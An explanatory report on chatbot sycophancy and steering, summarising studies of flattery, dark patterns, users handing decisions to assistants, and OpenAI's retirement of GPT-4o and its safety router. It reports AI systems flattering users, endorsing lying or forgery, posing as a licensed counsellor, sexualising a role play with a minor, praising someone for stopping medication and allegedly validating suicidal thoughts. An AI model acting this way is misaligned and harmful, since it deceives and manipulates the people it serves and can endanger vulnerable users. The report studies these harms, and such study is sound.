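The April update combined agreement with praise. Sun and Wang (2026) studied the two separately in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They asked 224 people in the United States to discuss driverless cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. They chose the subject because opinion on it was fairly evenly divided in a trial survey.

Each participant talked with one of four versions of the chatbot. All four began by giving arguments on both sides. Two then switched to giving only arguments that supported the participant's view, while the other two continued to present both sides. In each pair, one chatbot was complimentary, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other was neutral and professional.

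Afterwards, participants rated whether the chatbot seemed artificial, insincere or intent on pleasing them. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to get an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

| Manner | Took the user's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Taking the user's side made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic but made the neutral one seem more authentic. Participants who found their chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more.

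Agreement also reduced reactance, which Sun and Wang measured by how irritated people felt and how much they looked for flaws in the replies. Reactance averaged 2.09 with chatbots that took the user's side and 2.75 with chatbots that presented both sides. Lower reactance was associated with greater confidence in the chatbot's competence. Even a balanced reply can annoy someone who has just stated an opinion, and some of the extra trust in an agreeable assistant may come from avoiding that annoyance.

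People explained the chatbot's agreement differently depending on its manner. One man whose neutral chatbot had agreed with him wrote, "I think I was making good points." Another, whose chatbot had also praised him, called it disingenuous and compared it to a "yes man". In all, 26 people in his group expressed similar scepticism.

The effects were small. The combination of stance and manner explained about 2% of the variation in authenticity ratings. Participants barely noticed the difference in manner, scoring the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang measured authenticity rather than controlling it, so people may have judged a chatbot more authentic because they already trusted it.

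An assistant can praise users without seeming insincere. Users found the complimentary chatbot that presented both sides about as authentic as the neutral one that agreed with them. One woman liked that it "validated my side" while offering other viewpoints. This study gives little reason to think users would resent a friendly assistant that disagrees with them.

### Flattery in neutral language

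In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied approval of people's conduct, which is harder to check than agreement about facts. They tested 11 models from several companies on questions about personal life. The Decoder describes one question in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

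On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The set contained no posts from people in the right, so this figure doesn't separate flattery from poor judgement. A model that chose sides at random would have scored about the same. But the models also endorsed harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature, in 47% of the replies that took a clear position. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers' response to a critic, accepts that any single human standard is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and these roles call for different amounts of agreement.

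Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured the effects on users. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who received approval with those who received disapproval.

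| Outcome | Imagined dilemma | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morality | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |

The gains in trust were modest compared with the changes in how people judged themselves. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval from the assistant apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

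The remaining 801 people read similar replies, but the researchers told some that a human had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, yet its approval affected their judgement just as much, so general scepticism about AI did not protect them. Approval had a stronger effect on people who considered its source objective.

These experiments compared flattery with disapproval, not with balanced advice. In the live conversations, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The difference in trust could come from users liking the first, resenting the second, or both. In the April 2026 blog post *AI Chatbots and Trust*, Schneier quotes a description of the disapproving replies as "balanced", which is too generous. The researchers say they included no neutral comparison partly because people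 often took neutral replies as approval.

The claim that people could not tell flattery from objective advice also needs qualifying. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people called the flattering and the critical chatbot "objective", "fair" or unbiased about equally often. But each participant met only one of them, and nobody asked them to pick out the flattering one. The experiments show that people didn't recognise flattery spontaneously, but they didn't test whether people would recognise it when shown both replies.

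### Why people noticed one and missed the other

The wording accounts for part of the difference. The April update called people brilliant or divine, while the models that Cheng and colleagues tested rarely told users outright that they were right. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of someone who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model gave a reply that a reader can take for analysis, saying that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

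Users seem to trust an assistant more for agreeing with them when they can credit the agreement to the strength of their own case, but to find it manipulative when its praise goes beyond anything they have said or done. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this, as approval raised trust in the AI's morality less when the reply was warm and human-like than when it was plain. The style made no significant difference to whether people thought they were in the right, so more obvious flattery may damage the assistant's reputation without protecting the user.

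ChatGPT's users could also compare the update with how the assistant had talked to them the week before, whereas participants in the experiments used an unfamiliar chatbot once. Users could show each other their conversations too, and someone reading praise addressed to a stranger has no reason to be pleased by it.

Public complaints about the flattery don't show that most users noticed it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if only one in 10,000 had found the praise absurd and complained, that would still have been 50,000 people. Users in OpenAI's trial had liked the update, much as participants in the experiments preferred approval. Some people were attached enough to GPT-4o to protest when OpenAI later removed it.

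The withdrawal probably left the milder kind of flattery in place. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI went back to the version of GPT-4o dated 20 November 2024, which Cheng and colleagues used to write the approving replies for their imagined dilemmas. If that report is right, the version OpenAI described as more balanced still told people they had done nothing wrong when most human readers disagreed.

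Schneier argues that chatbots flatter people because companies have chosen this for profit, not because anything about chatbots requires it. OpenAI's account partly supports him, since the company decided to reward approval and released the update despite its testers' doubts. But it did not set out to make the model flatter people, and it withdrew the update within days. Carelessness about a known risk is therefore a fairer charge in this case than deliberate manipulation. The charge of carelessness is less fair if a company knows that its model flatters people and keeps it that way because they come back.

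### Showing users what happens inside the model

If a model's wording hides flattery, its activations, the internal lists of numbers that Lasnier and colleagues adjusted, might reveal it. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration to LLM Behavioral Drift*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built a chat window that displays these activations for six traits: sycophancy, empathy, toxicity, romantic behaviour, sophistication and roboticness.

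1. The researchers instruct the model to answer 40 questions sycophantically and honestly, using several versions of each instruction, and average the activations for each kind of answer.
2. They subtract the honest average from the sycophantic one. The result, *v*, is a direction that represents sycophancy inside the model.
3. After each message from the user, and before the model replies, the program takes the current activations, *a*, and calculates how far they point in that direction: *s* = (*a* · *v*)/‖*v*‖². If *v* were only (3, 1) and *a* were (2, −1), *s* would be (6 − 1)/10, or 0.5.
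4. It rescales the scores so that the user sees a position between "honest" and "sycophantic".

The researchers tested the display on 246 people, using a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Everyone first had a ten-minute conversation without the display. In a second conversation, 81 people again had no display, 85 saw a fixed chart based on the chatbot's initial instructions, and 80 saw a chart that updated after each message and showed which trait had changed most. Participants then rated the chatbot on all six traits, and the researchers calculated the typical distance between these ratings and the model's average internal scores.

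Without a chart, people's ratings differed from the scores by about 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, and talking to the chatbot did not bring them closer. Having either chart reduced the error by 0.36 standard deviations, and the changing chart did better than the fixed one by 0.32. These are modest improvements. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 64% of people with a chart did better than the average person without one. Over the study, people who never had a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour and trusted it more, but they became no more accurate.

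The result is weak evidence about flattery in particular, because the error pools all six traits. Messages written to provoke sycophancy raised its score by only 0.06 for an ordinary assistant and 0.14 for a role-playing one, while messages written to provoke empathy raised that score by 0.66 and 0.69. The participants may therefore have seen very little sycophancy. One person with the fixed chart made the opposite mistake and rated the chatbot mildly sycophantic, although its scores strongly indicated honesty.

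The experiment also judges accuracy against the chatbot's internal scores, some of which people with a chart had seen. One participant ignored the changing chart and called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", although its empathy score was negative throughout. The researchers count this as a large error, but the replies did read as supportive, and a user may care more about the replies than about the activations. A better test for flattery would check whether the display helps people reject approval they don't deserve.

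### How models score now

Published scores give no clear ranking of today's assistants. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, a leaderboard with results from April 2026, lists sycophancy rates of 68 for Gemini 3 Flash, 53 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 34 for GPT-4o. Lower is better, so GPT-4o, the model behind the 2025 scandal, did better than its successor GPT-5.2. But on a different test, listed in Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, GPT-4o scored 14.5 and two versions of GPT-5 scored 5.2 and 4. The tests evidently measure different behaviour, so a low score on one does not guarantee candour in general.

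Both sets of results predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and comparable figures for these models do not seem to be public. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A model that finds fault with everything would do well on a test that counts only undeserved agreement. A test of candour also has to include users who are right and measure whether the assistant tells them so.

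## Steering in ordinary conversations

An assistant steers users when it pushes them, without being asked, towards a view, choice or behaviour. Steering is broader than flattery, which can change people's opinions of themselves without anyone intending it. People in interviews usually object to steering once they recognise it, but users in real conversations often ask an assistant to judge or decide for them, and they tend to approve of the result.

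### One risky decision

Some ways of influencing a decision respect the person making it. Suppose a hillwalker tells an assistant that she is going to cross the Cairngorms, a mountain range in Scotland, alone in January, and asks for a packing list. The trip is lawful, and the danger is mainly to her. The additions in this table are invented.

| Kind of influence | What the assistant adds | Effect on her choice |
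|---|---|---|
| Warning | "You'll have about seven hours of daylight, and whiteouts can make it very hard to navigate." | Gives her facts that bear on the risk |
| Advice | "I'd take a partner or stay in the valleys." | Gives her an opinion she can ignore |
| Persuasion | "Please wait until a friend can come. If you break an ankle, nobody will be there to fetch help." | Tries to change her mind with reasons she can examine |
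| Nudging | A list for a valley route, with an offer to redo it for the high one | Makes one option easier and leaves the other open |
| Manipulation | "Mountain rescue teams don't go out in January", which is false | Gets round her judgement |

The false claim might save her life, but it would still be manipulation because her decision would be based on something the assistant made up. Manipulation can also push people towards danger. Telling her "You've never let fear decide for you" appeals only to her self-image and gives her no information about the mountains. Nudging is acceptable here because the assistant says which route the list is for. If it left out the equipment for the high route without telling her, she might set off without it.

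She asked only for a list, so even the accurate warning is uninvited. One warning is still reasonable because it takes a few seconds to read and could matter a great deal. If she replies that she has walked there for ten winters and has left her route with a friend, another warning tells her nothing new and will probably provoke reactance.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version forbids an assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Under the spec, steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selectively emphasising some viewpoints. An assistant may raise a concern when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision.

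Anthropic's January 2026 constitution covers the hillwalker's case almost directly. When a lawful activity is dangerous only to the person asking, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. The constitution also warns against lecturing and paternalism, and treats influence as suspect if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing it or the person would be upset to learn of it. The warning about daylight passes that test, but the claim about mountain rescue does not.

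OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents would both allow an assistant to give one honest warning and then a complete packing list, and both rule out hidden agendas. OpenAI's covers balance between viewpoints in more detail, while Anthropic's goes further into which means of influence are legitimate. Anthropic also accepts users' reliance on Claude only where they would endorse it on reflection, which is much harder to check than whether they are pleased at the time. Both documents describe what the companies want, so evidence about what assistants do has to come from elsewhere.

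### What users notice and what they excuse

Designers use the term "dark patterns" for features that mislead or pressure people, such as a cookie banner that makes accepting easy and refusing tedious. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used earlier research and 482 reported incidents to identify 11 dark patterns in chatbots' replies. They then interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. For each pattern, participants read a manipulative reply and a neutral reply to the same request, and said whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. The table shows the three patterns participants noticed most often and the three they noticed least.

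| Pattern | What the chatbot did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated intimacy | Turned a role play sexual although the user was 14 | 31 of 34 |
| Brand favouritism | Recommended products to someone who had asked only about light and sleep | 31 of 34 |
| Simulated authority | Posed as a licensed counsellor | 29 of 34 |
| Interaction padding | Explained a simple coding error at great length | 19 of 34 |
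| Excessive flattery | Gave the user an inflated estimate of their IQ | 17 of 34 |
| Undisclosed training sources | Summarised an article from behind a paywall | 15 of 34 |

People noticed when a chatbot broke a strong social rule or seemed to be selling something, but they tended to excuse behaviour that looked like ordinary politeness or thoroughness. In one scenario, a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. One participant found this "heart-warming" but felt deceived after reading the neutral reply, which recommended seeing a healthcare provider. Outside a study, the user would have seen only the praise.

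Shi and colleagues report that participants recognised the manipulation in 83% of cases, but also that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns, or 68%. The higher figure may include people who saw the problem only after the interviewer had explained it. Both figures are probably higher than in daily life, where nobody asks users to look for manipulation. Neither figure accounts for how often people suspected the neutral replies, so some participants may have been generally suspicious rather than good at spotting manipulation.

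People sometimes preferred the manipulative reply even when they had recognised the pattern, doing so in 57 of 310 such cases. One of the 31 people who noticed the product recommendations preferred that reply, compared with eight of the 25 who recognised the flattery and ten of the 19 who recognised the problem with the paywalled article. The paywall example fits the idea of manipulation only loosely, since the reader gets what they asked for and any harm is to the publisher.

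Participants also disagreed about who was responsible. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When it made up part of a list of academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. They may have seen the false licence as something a company had designed or allowed, and the false references as a malfunction. Six people blamed the user for being taken in by flattery.

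*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), from the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, gives a longer list of 37 patterns. They concern data collection, misleading information, prolonged use, false emotional connection and pressure to spend. Joshi and colleagues took the patterns from published research and looked for examples in chatbots, so the list shows what can happen but not how often.

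Some of the patterns Joshi and colleagues describe are in the interface. When ChatGPT suggests a break after a long session, "Keep chatting" appears on a large black button, while the option to stop is small plain text that reads "This was helpful". Other patterns are in the chatbot's own words. Meta AI told a tester who wanted to share a secret, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although a company's employees may read its chat logs. Joshi and colleagues count a pattern whether or not anyone intended it. That makes sense for protecting users, who are misled either way, but finding a pattern does not prove bad faith.

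### Political slant and advertising

Users are less likely to object to steering when it supports views they already hold. One interview participant objected to a reply that favoured one side in an election, and added that a supporter of that side would "be happy and believe it and tell people".

Party loyalty seems to explain only part of why Americans see political slant in chatbots. In the largest study of these perceptions, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), more than 10,000 people compared answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On average, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and on many questions Democrats agreed with Republicans about this. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant and Republicans became more interested in using the models.

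Perceived slant is good evidence of how answers come across, but weaker evidence that a model is biased. Users can see slant in an accurate answer when the facts favour one party, or see balance in an answer that treats a weak claim as equal to a strong one. The study also does not show that any company meant to influence its users' politics. It does give companies a reason to test answers on people with different views, since people who share a slant may not notice it.

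Advertising gives a company a direct financial reason to steer users. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and promised to label them and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Users can check for labels, but they can't tell whether an answer would have been different without the advertiser, so they have to trust OpenAI on the second promise or rely on someone outside the company to check.

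The product recommendations in the interviews had no label. A user asked which colour of light helps people sleep, and the chatbot answered, then suggested lamps for $129.99 and $19.99. A few participants found this convenient, and it might have been if the user had wanted to buy a lamp. But readers could not tell whether anyone had paid for the suggestions, so they had no cue to examine them more closely. Joshi and colleagues recommend clear labels on paid content and say companies should not use emotional attachment to drive purchases.

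### When users hand over the decision

Interviews with invented scenarios can't show how often assistants distort people's judgement in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, so the study had access to data that outsiders rarely see, but the company was also helping to assess its own product.

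The researchers looked for three kinds of harm. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort the person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could distort their value judgement by pressuring them to put economic needs above the environment. Or it could distort their action by drafting a public comment that does not express their real position.

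A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that had little to do with these harms, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's.

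Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the harms appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health, but in under 1% of those on software.

Besides the potential for harm, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that a distortion had actually taken hold, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none. They think these figures are probably minimums, because people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant. But when events are this rare, even a few false alarms per 10,000 conversations could inflate the count.

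Users had asked for most of this, so it was not steering in the strict sense. They wanted to know whether a partner loved them, who was right in a quarrel or what to write to an ex. Claude often gave a firm verdict, calling people "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. It sometimes wrote out complete romantic messages and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users seldom objected to the verdicts or the messages.

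Deferring to someone else can be sensible, and *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) does not treat it as harmful in itself. The paper separates requests for a verdict, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", from requests for help with thinking, such as asking what might make the criticism fair or unfair. In two public collections of chats, users asked for a verdict in more than 90% of personal requests about understanding people or judging conduct. Requests about what to do or say were more evenly divided between the two types.

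### Approval now and regret later

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares approval in the affected conversations with the average for all rated conversations.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
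| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Approval fell when people realised something had gone wrong. Some who had sent messages written by Claude said "it wasn't me" or wished they had listened to their own intuition. People who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it, so they had no reason to rate the conversation lower. A thumbs-up therefore doesn't show whether the assistant helped or misled the user.

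The ratings do not prove that people like losing control. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left more of the decision to them. The evidence of regret also came from the conversations in which users got the advice, so it includes only people who returned to the same chat to complain.

*LLMs as Oracles* comes closer to showing what users think on reflection. The researchers analysed about 140,000 messages from 52 people who donated their chat histories, some going back to 2022, and showed each person a summary of their own use. People had underestimated how often they asked for verdicts. Many were surprised and dissatisfied, and said they intended to change. The odds that a personal request asked for a verdict had risen by about 40% a year, although such requests had not clearly grown as a share of all messages.

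This dissatisfaction may partly reflect the researchers' wording. The summaries contrasted "Tell me what to think or do" with "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of the first. The 52 were also a small group willing to hand over years of chats. Still, they were judging a pattern that no single rating could have shown them. For example, learning that they had asked for 200 verdicts on their relationship can bother someone who was happy with each answer.

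Companies that train models on users' ratings could therefore reward the behaviour that users later regret. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness during training, using 360 prompts designed to invite this behaviour. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not make distorting replies much more or less common.

### Asking instead of guessing

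An assistant that doesn't know what a user wants can ask. It might ask the hillwalker which route she is taking and whether she has winter experience. Her answers would change the list and let the assistant leave out warnings she doesn't need.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested clarifying questions with 180 people, who used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Each task came with three fixed requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, while the others got a recommendation straight away. Everyone saw one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one of them.

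| | Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | Average time reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 61% | 39% | 81 seconds |
| Two questions first | 76% | 52% | 55 seconds |

People who answered questions were more satisfied and felt the assistant understood them better, although their general trust in it was no higher. They also accepted more recommendations, both correct and faulty. The gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed (22 points without questions and 24 with them), so the questions did not make people better at telling correct recommendations from faulty ones.

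People missed faults more easily when these concerned something the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that suited their answer but would arrive after their one-week deadline. People accepted 60% of recommendations with faults of this kind and 43% of those with other faults. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering questions makes people feel understood and so less inclined to check.

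Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the questions let the assistant match people's preferences. When it didn't ask, it chose between the options at random. A real assistant would usually guess better, so the experiment may exaggerate the benefits of asking. An assistant could keep those benefits and make faults easier to catch by listing the user's requirements next to its recommendation and showing how the recommendation meets each one.

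An assistant's questions can also serve the company that runs it. Joshi and colleagues count it as a dark pattern that ChatGPT and Claude asked for room dimensions when someone wanted furniture advice. This seems harsh, since furniture has to fit the room. They accept that such questions can be helpful, and their concern is stronger when an assistant keeps asking for details. A question is fair if the answer would change the reply, and the user should be able to skip it.

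### When a user is at risk

The case for respecting a person's choice depends on their being able to make one. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an imminent threat to safety, in about one in 300 conversations. They argue that in a crisis, immediate safety should come before autonomy, because protecting someone's independence could delay the help they need.

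Suppose the hillwalker adds that she hasn't slept for four days and doesn't expect to come back. The assistant should stop treating her message as a question about equipment. It should ask directly whether she is thinking of killing herself, urge her to contact emergency services or a crisis line, and encourage her to reach someone who can be with her. If she is thinking of suicide, she may feel differently in a week, but she could not undo it.

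Going along with someone in that state can do serious harm. Joshi and colleagues describe a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide. His parents allege that a chatbot presented his suicidal thoughts as legitimate and something to be proud of. Agreeing with him would have looked like respect for his wishes only to someone who ignored his condition.

Assistants will sometimes misread people, for example by mistaking a novelist's research for a threat. An unnecessary question about someone's safety does little harm if the assistant asks it kindly and accepts a clear answer. Refusing all further help because a trip is dangerous would do much more harm, so the assistant needs a stronger reason than the risk alone.

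Even in an emergency, the assistant should be open about what it is doing. It can tell the hillwalker that it won't help plan the trip tonight because it is worried for her life. If it falsely told her that the roads were closed, she could check within a minute, and she might then distrust the crisis line number it gave her.

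## The removal of GPT-4o and the silent router

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. In August, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In September, users discovered that ChatGPT was answering some sensitive or emotional messages with a different model from the one they had selected. Some people were angry because they had lost GPT-4o, some because OpenAI hadn't told them it was switching models, and some because the answers seemed worse. Many had all three complaints, but each needs a different remedy.

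### From GPT-5's launch to GPT-4o's retirement

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* presented the change as a simplification, with a single system that switched automatically between models. Paying users could still choose between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking, a slower version that reasons at length before answering, but most people lost access to GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

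Users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as a "legacy" option. The Decoder reported that the company also let users set GPT-5 to Auto, Fast or Thinking, and that hovering over the Regenerate button now showed which model had written an answer.

GPT-4o lasted another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers liked its warmth and needed time to move their work elsewhere. It said that newer models now let people adjust the assistant's tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that percentage covers all ChatGPT users, it understates demand among those who could choose GPT-4o, because free users couldn't. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% may be hundreds of thousands of people.

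OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* told users that their old conversations would continue with newer models. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, the interface that connects other software to OpenAI's models. But Wu notes that the API version matching ChatGPT's most recent GPT-4o was no longer available from 17 February. The newest fixed version that remained was from November 2024, so people who moved to the API to keep the model they knew got an earlier one.

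The campaign continued anyway. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, describes a proposal that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API.

### How the safety router worked

A router is software that selects which model answers a message. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews new safety features for ChatGPT* (2025), GPT-5's router analysed each prompt and sent it to the model it rated best suited to the task. For example, a hard mathematics problem might go to a reasoning model, and a request for a synonym to a faster one.

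OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that the router would soon respond to emotional risk as well. When it detected signs of acute distress, for example, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected".

Users noticed the switching on 27 September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he said that the router worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

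Suppose a novelist has selected GPT-4o to help with a chapter about a widow:

1. She asks for help with some dialogue. The router finds nothing sensitive, and GPT-4o answers.
2. She pastes in a paragraph where the widow says she sees no reason to go on. The router treats this as possible distress and sends it to GPT-5, which replies more cautiously and suggests a crisis line.
3. She asks for another word for "grey", and GPT-4o answers again.

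The menu shows GPT-4o throughout. She may conclude that GPT-4o has become erratic, or that OpenAI has quietly made it worse.

Users had some ways to find out about a switch. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, one person reported a message under some replies saying that GPT-5 had written them, although the menu had not changed. However, The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched models. The offer to name the model on request helps only people who already suspect a switch.

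In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user accused OpenAI of giving inconsistent explanations. OpenAI had announced the plan 25 days earlier, so "undisclosed" goes too far. But OpenAI had promised a reasoning model, and the user found messages going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety, even when GPT-5 was selected. OpenAI's example had been acute distress, which sounds much narrower than Turley's "sensitive and emotional topics". heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch.

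On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, and said it now handled messages showing signs of distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. From then on, the router sent these messages to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o.

### What the protesters wanted

Two studies analysed #Keep4o posts on the social network X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts in English from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two people coded every post. Wu collected posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-4o, to classify the 57,419 that were clear enough to code. The table gives shares of all the posts in each study, though the two studies' categories match only roughly.

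| Subject | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 13% expressed practical dependence | 5% gave personal support or a history of working together as a reason to keep GPT-4o |
| Attachment | 27% expressed attachment to the model | 15% gave trust or an emotional bond as a reason |
| Choice | 5% explicitly described losing a choice | 10% demanded more control over models |
| Trust in OpenAI | Not counted separately | 15% were mainly about this, and 22% demanded accountability |

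Lai's figure for practical dependence overstates how many posts were about work. The category includes 143 posts about things like feeling understood or gaining confidence, and only 55 about productivity, or 4% of all posts. Posts about attachment were much more common. One user, who had given the assistant a name, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

The protest was about more than companionship. In Wu's study, 40% of posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to the changes, and a post could give two. Of these posts, 37% cited trust or an emotional bond, 31% the style or quality of the replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Slightly more posts demanded accountability from OpenAI than demanded access to GPT-4o. Of all posts, 10% objected to routing or other interference with how the model behaved.

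Lai also tested whether losing a choice made people talk about their rights, as reactance would predict. Of the 31 posts with coercive words such as "forced", 16 (52%) used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that mentioned a lost choice mildly or not at all. Posts with coercive words were no more likely to express grief. But the sample is small, and posts that plainly described losing a choice without coercive words were no more likely than the rest to mention rights. People who write in political terms may use both "forced" and "rights", so the result fits reactance but doesn't show that it drove the protest.

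Neither study shows what ChatGPT's users in general thought. Anyone who preferred GPT-5, or never noticed the change, had little reason to post under #Keep4o. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, which posted about ten times each on average. Wu's percentages are also provisional, because the reliability checks so far cover only the reasons and used one human coder on a sample of 200 posts.

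### Opinion on Reddit before and after releases

Reddit posts reflect a wider range of users, since people there discuss new models whether or not they have joined a campaign. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) draws on 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025. The researchers used a language model to identify which AI models each post mentioned and whether it was positive, negative or neutral about them. They then compared equal periods before and after each release. The table shows changes in percentage points.

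| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI release in the study. Negative posts about OpenAI had already been rising, but only by about 0.12 points a week. At that rate, a 10.3-point increase would have taken nearly two years. Users complained about the forced upgrade, the loss of GPT-4o, and broken writing and coding workflows.

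A launch can also be received badly when no model is removed. DeepSeek R1 was received worse than GPT-5, largely because high demand caused errors and downtime. GPT-4o's own launch in 2024 caused a 19.4-point rise in posts about unmet expectations, the study's largest increase in any theme, because OpenAI had demonstrated voice and video features that most people couldn't yet use.

After GPT-5.1 came out, Reddit posts about removed features and unreliability fell sharply. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this a partial recovery, because the anger subsided but little enthusiasm replaced it. Reddit users aren't typical, and the timing can't prove that a release caused each change.

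### The case for routing people in distress

OpenAI argued that people who turn to ChatGPT in a crisis should get the model that handles crises best. It said that in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to prompt into breaking them. It had also consulted more than 90 physicians about how its models should respond in mental health contexts. The parents of Adam Raine, whose case the previous section described, had recently sued the company.

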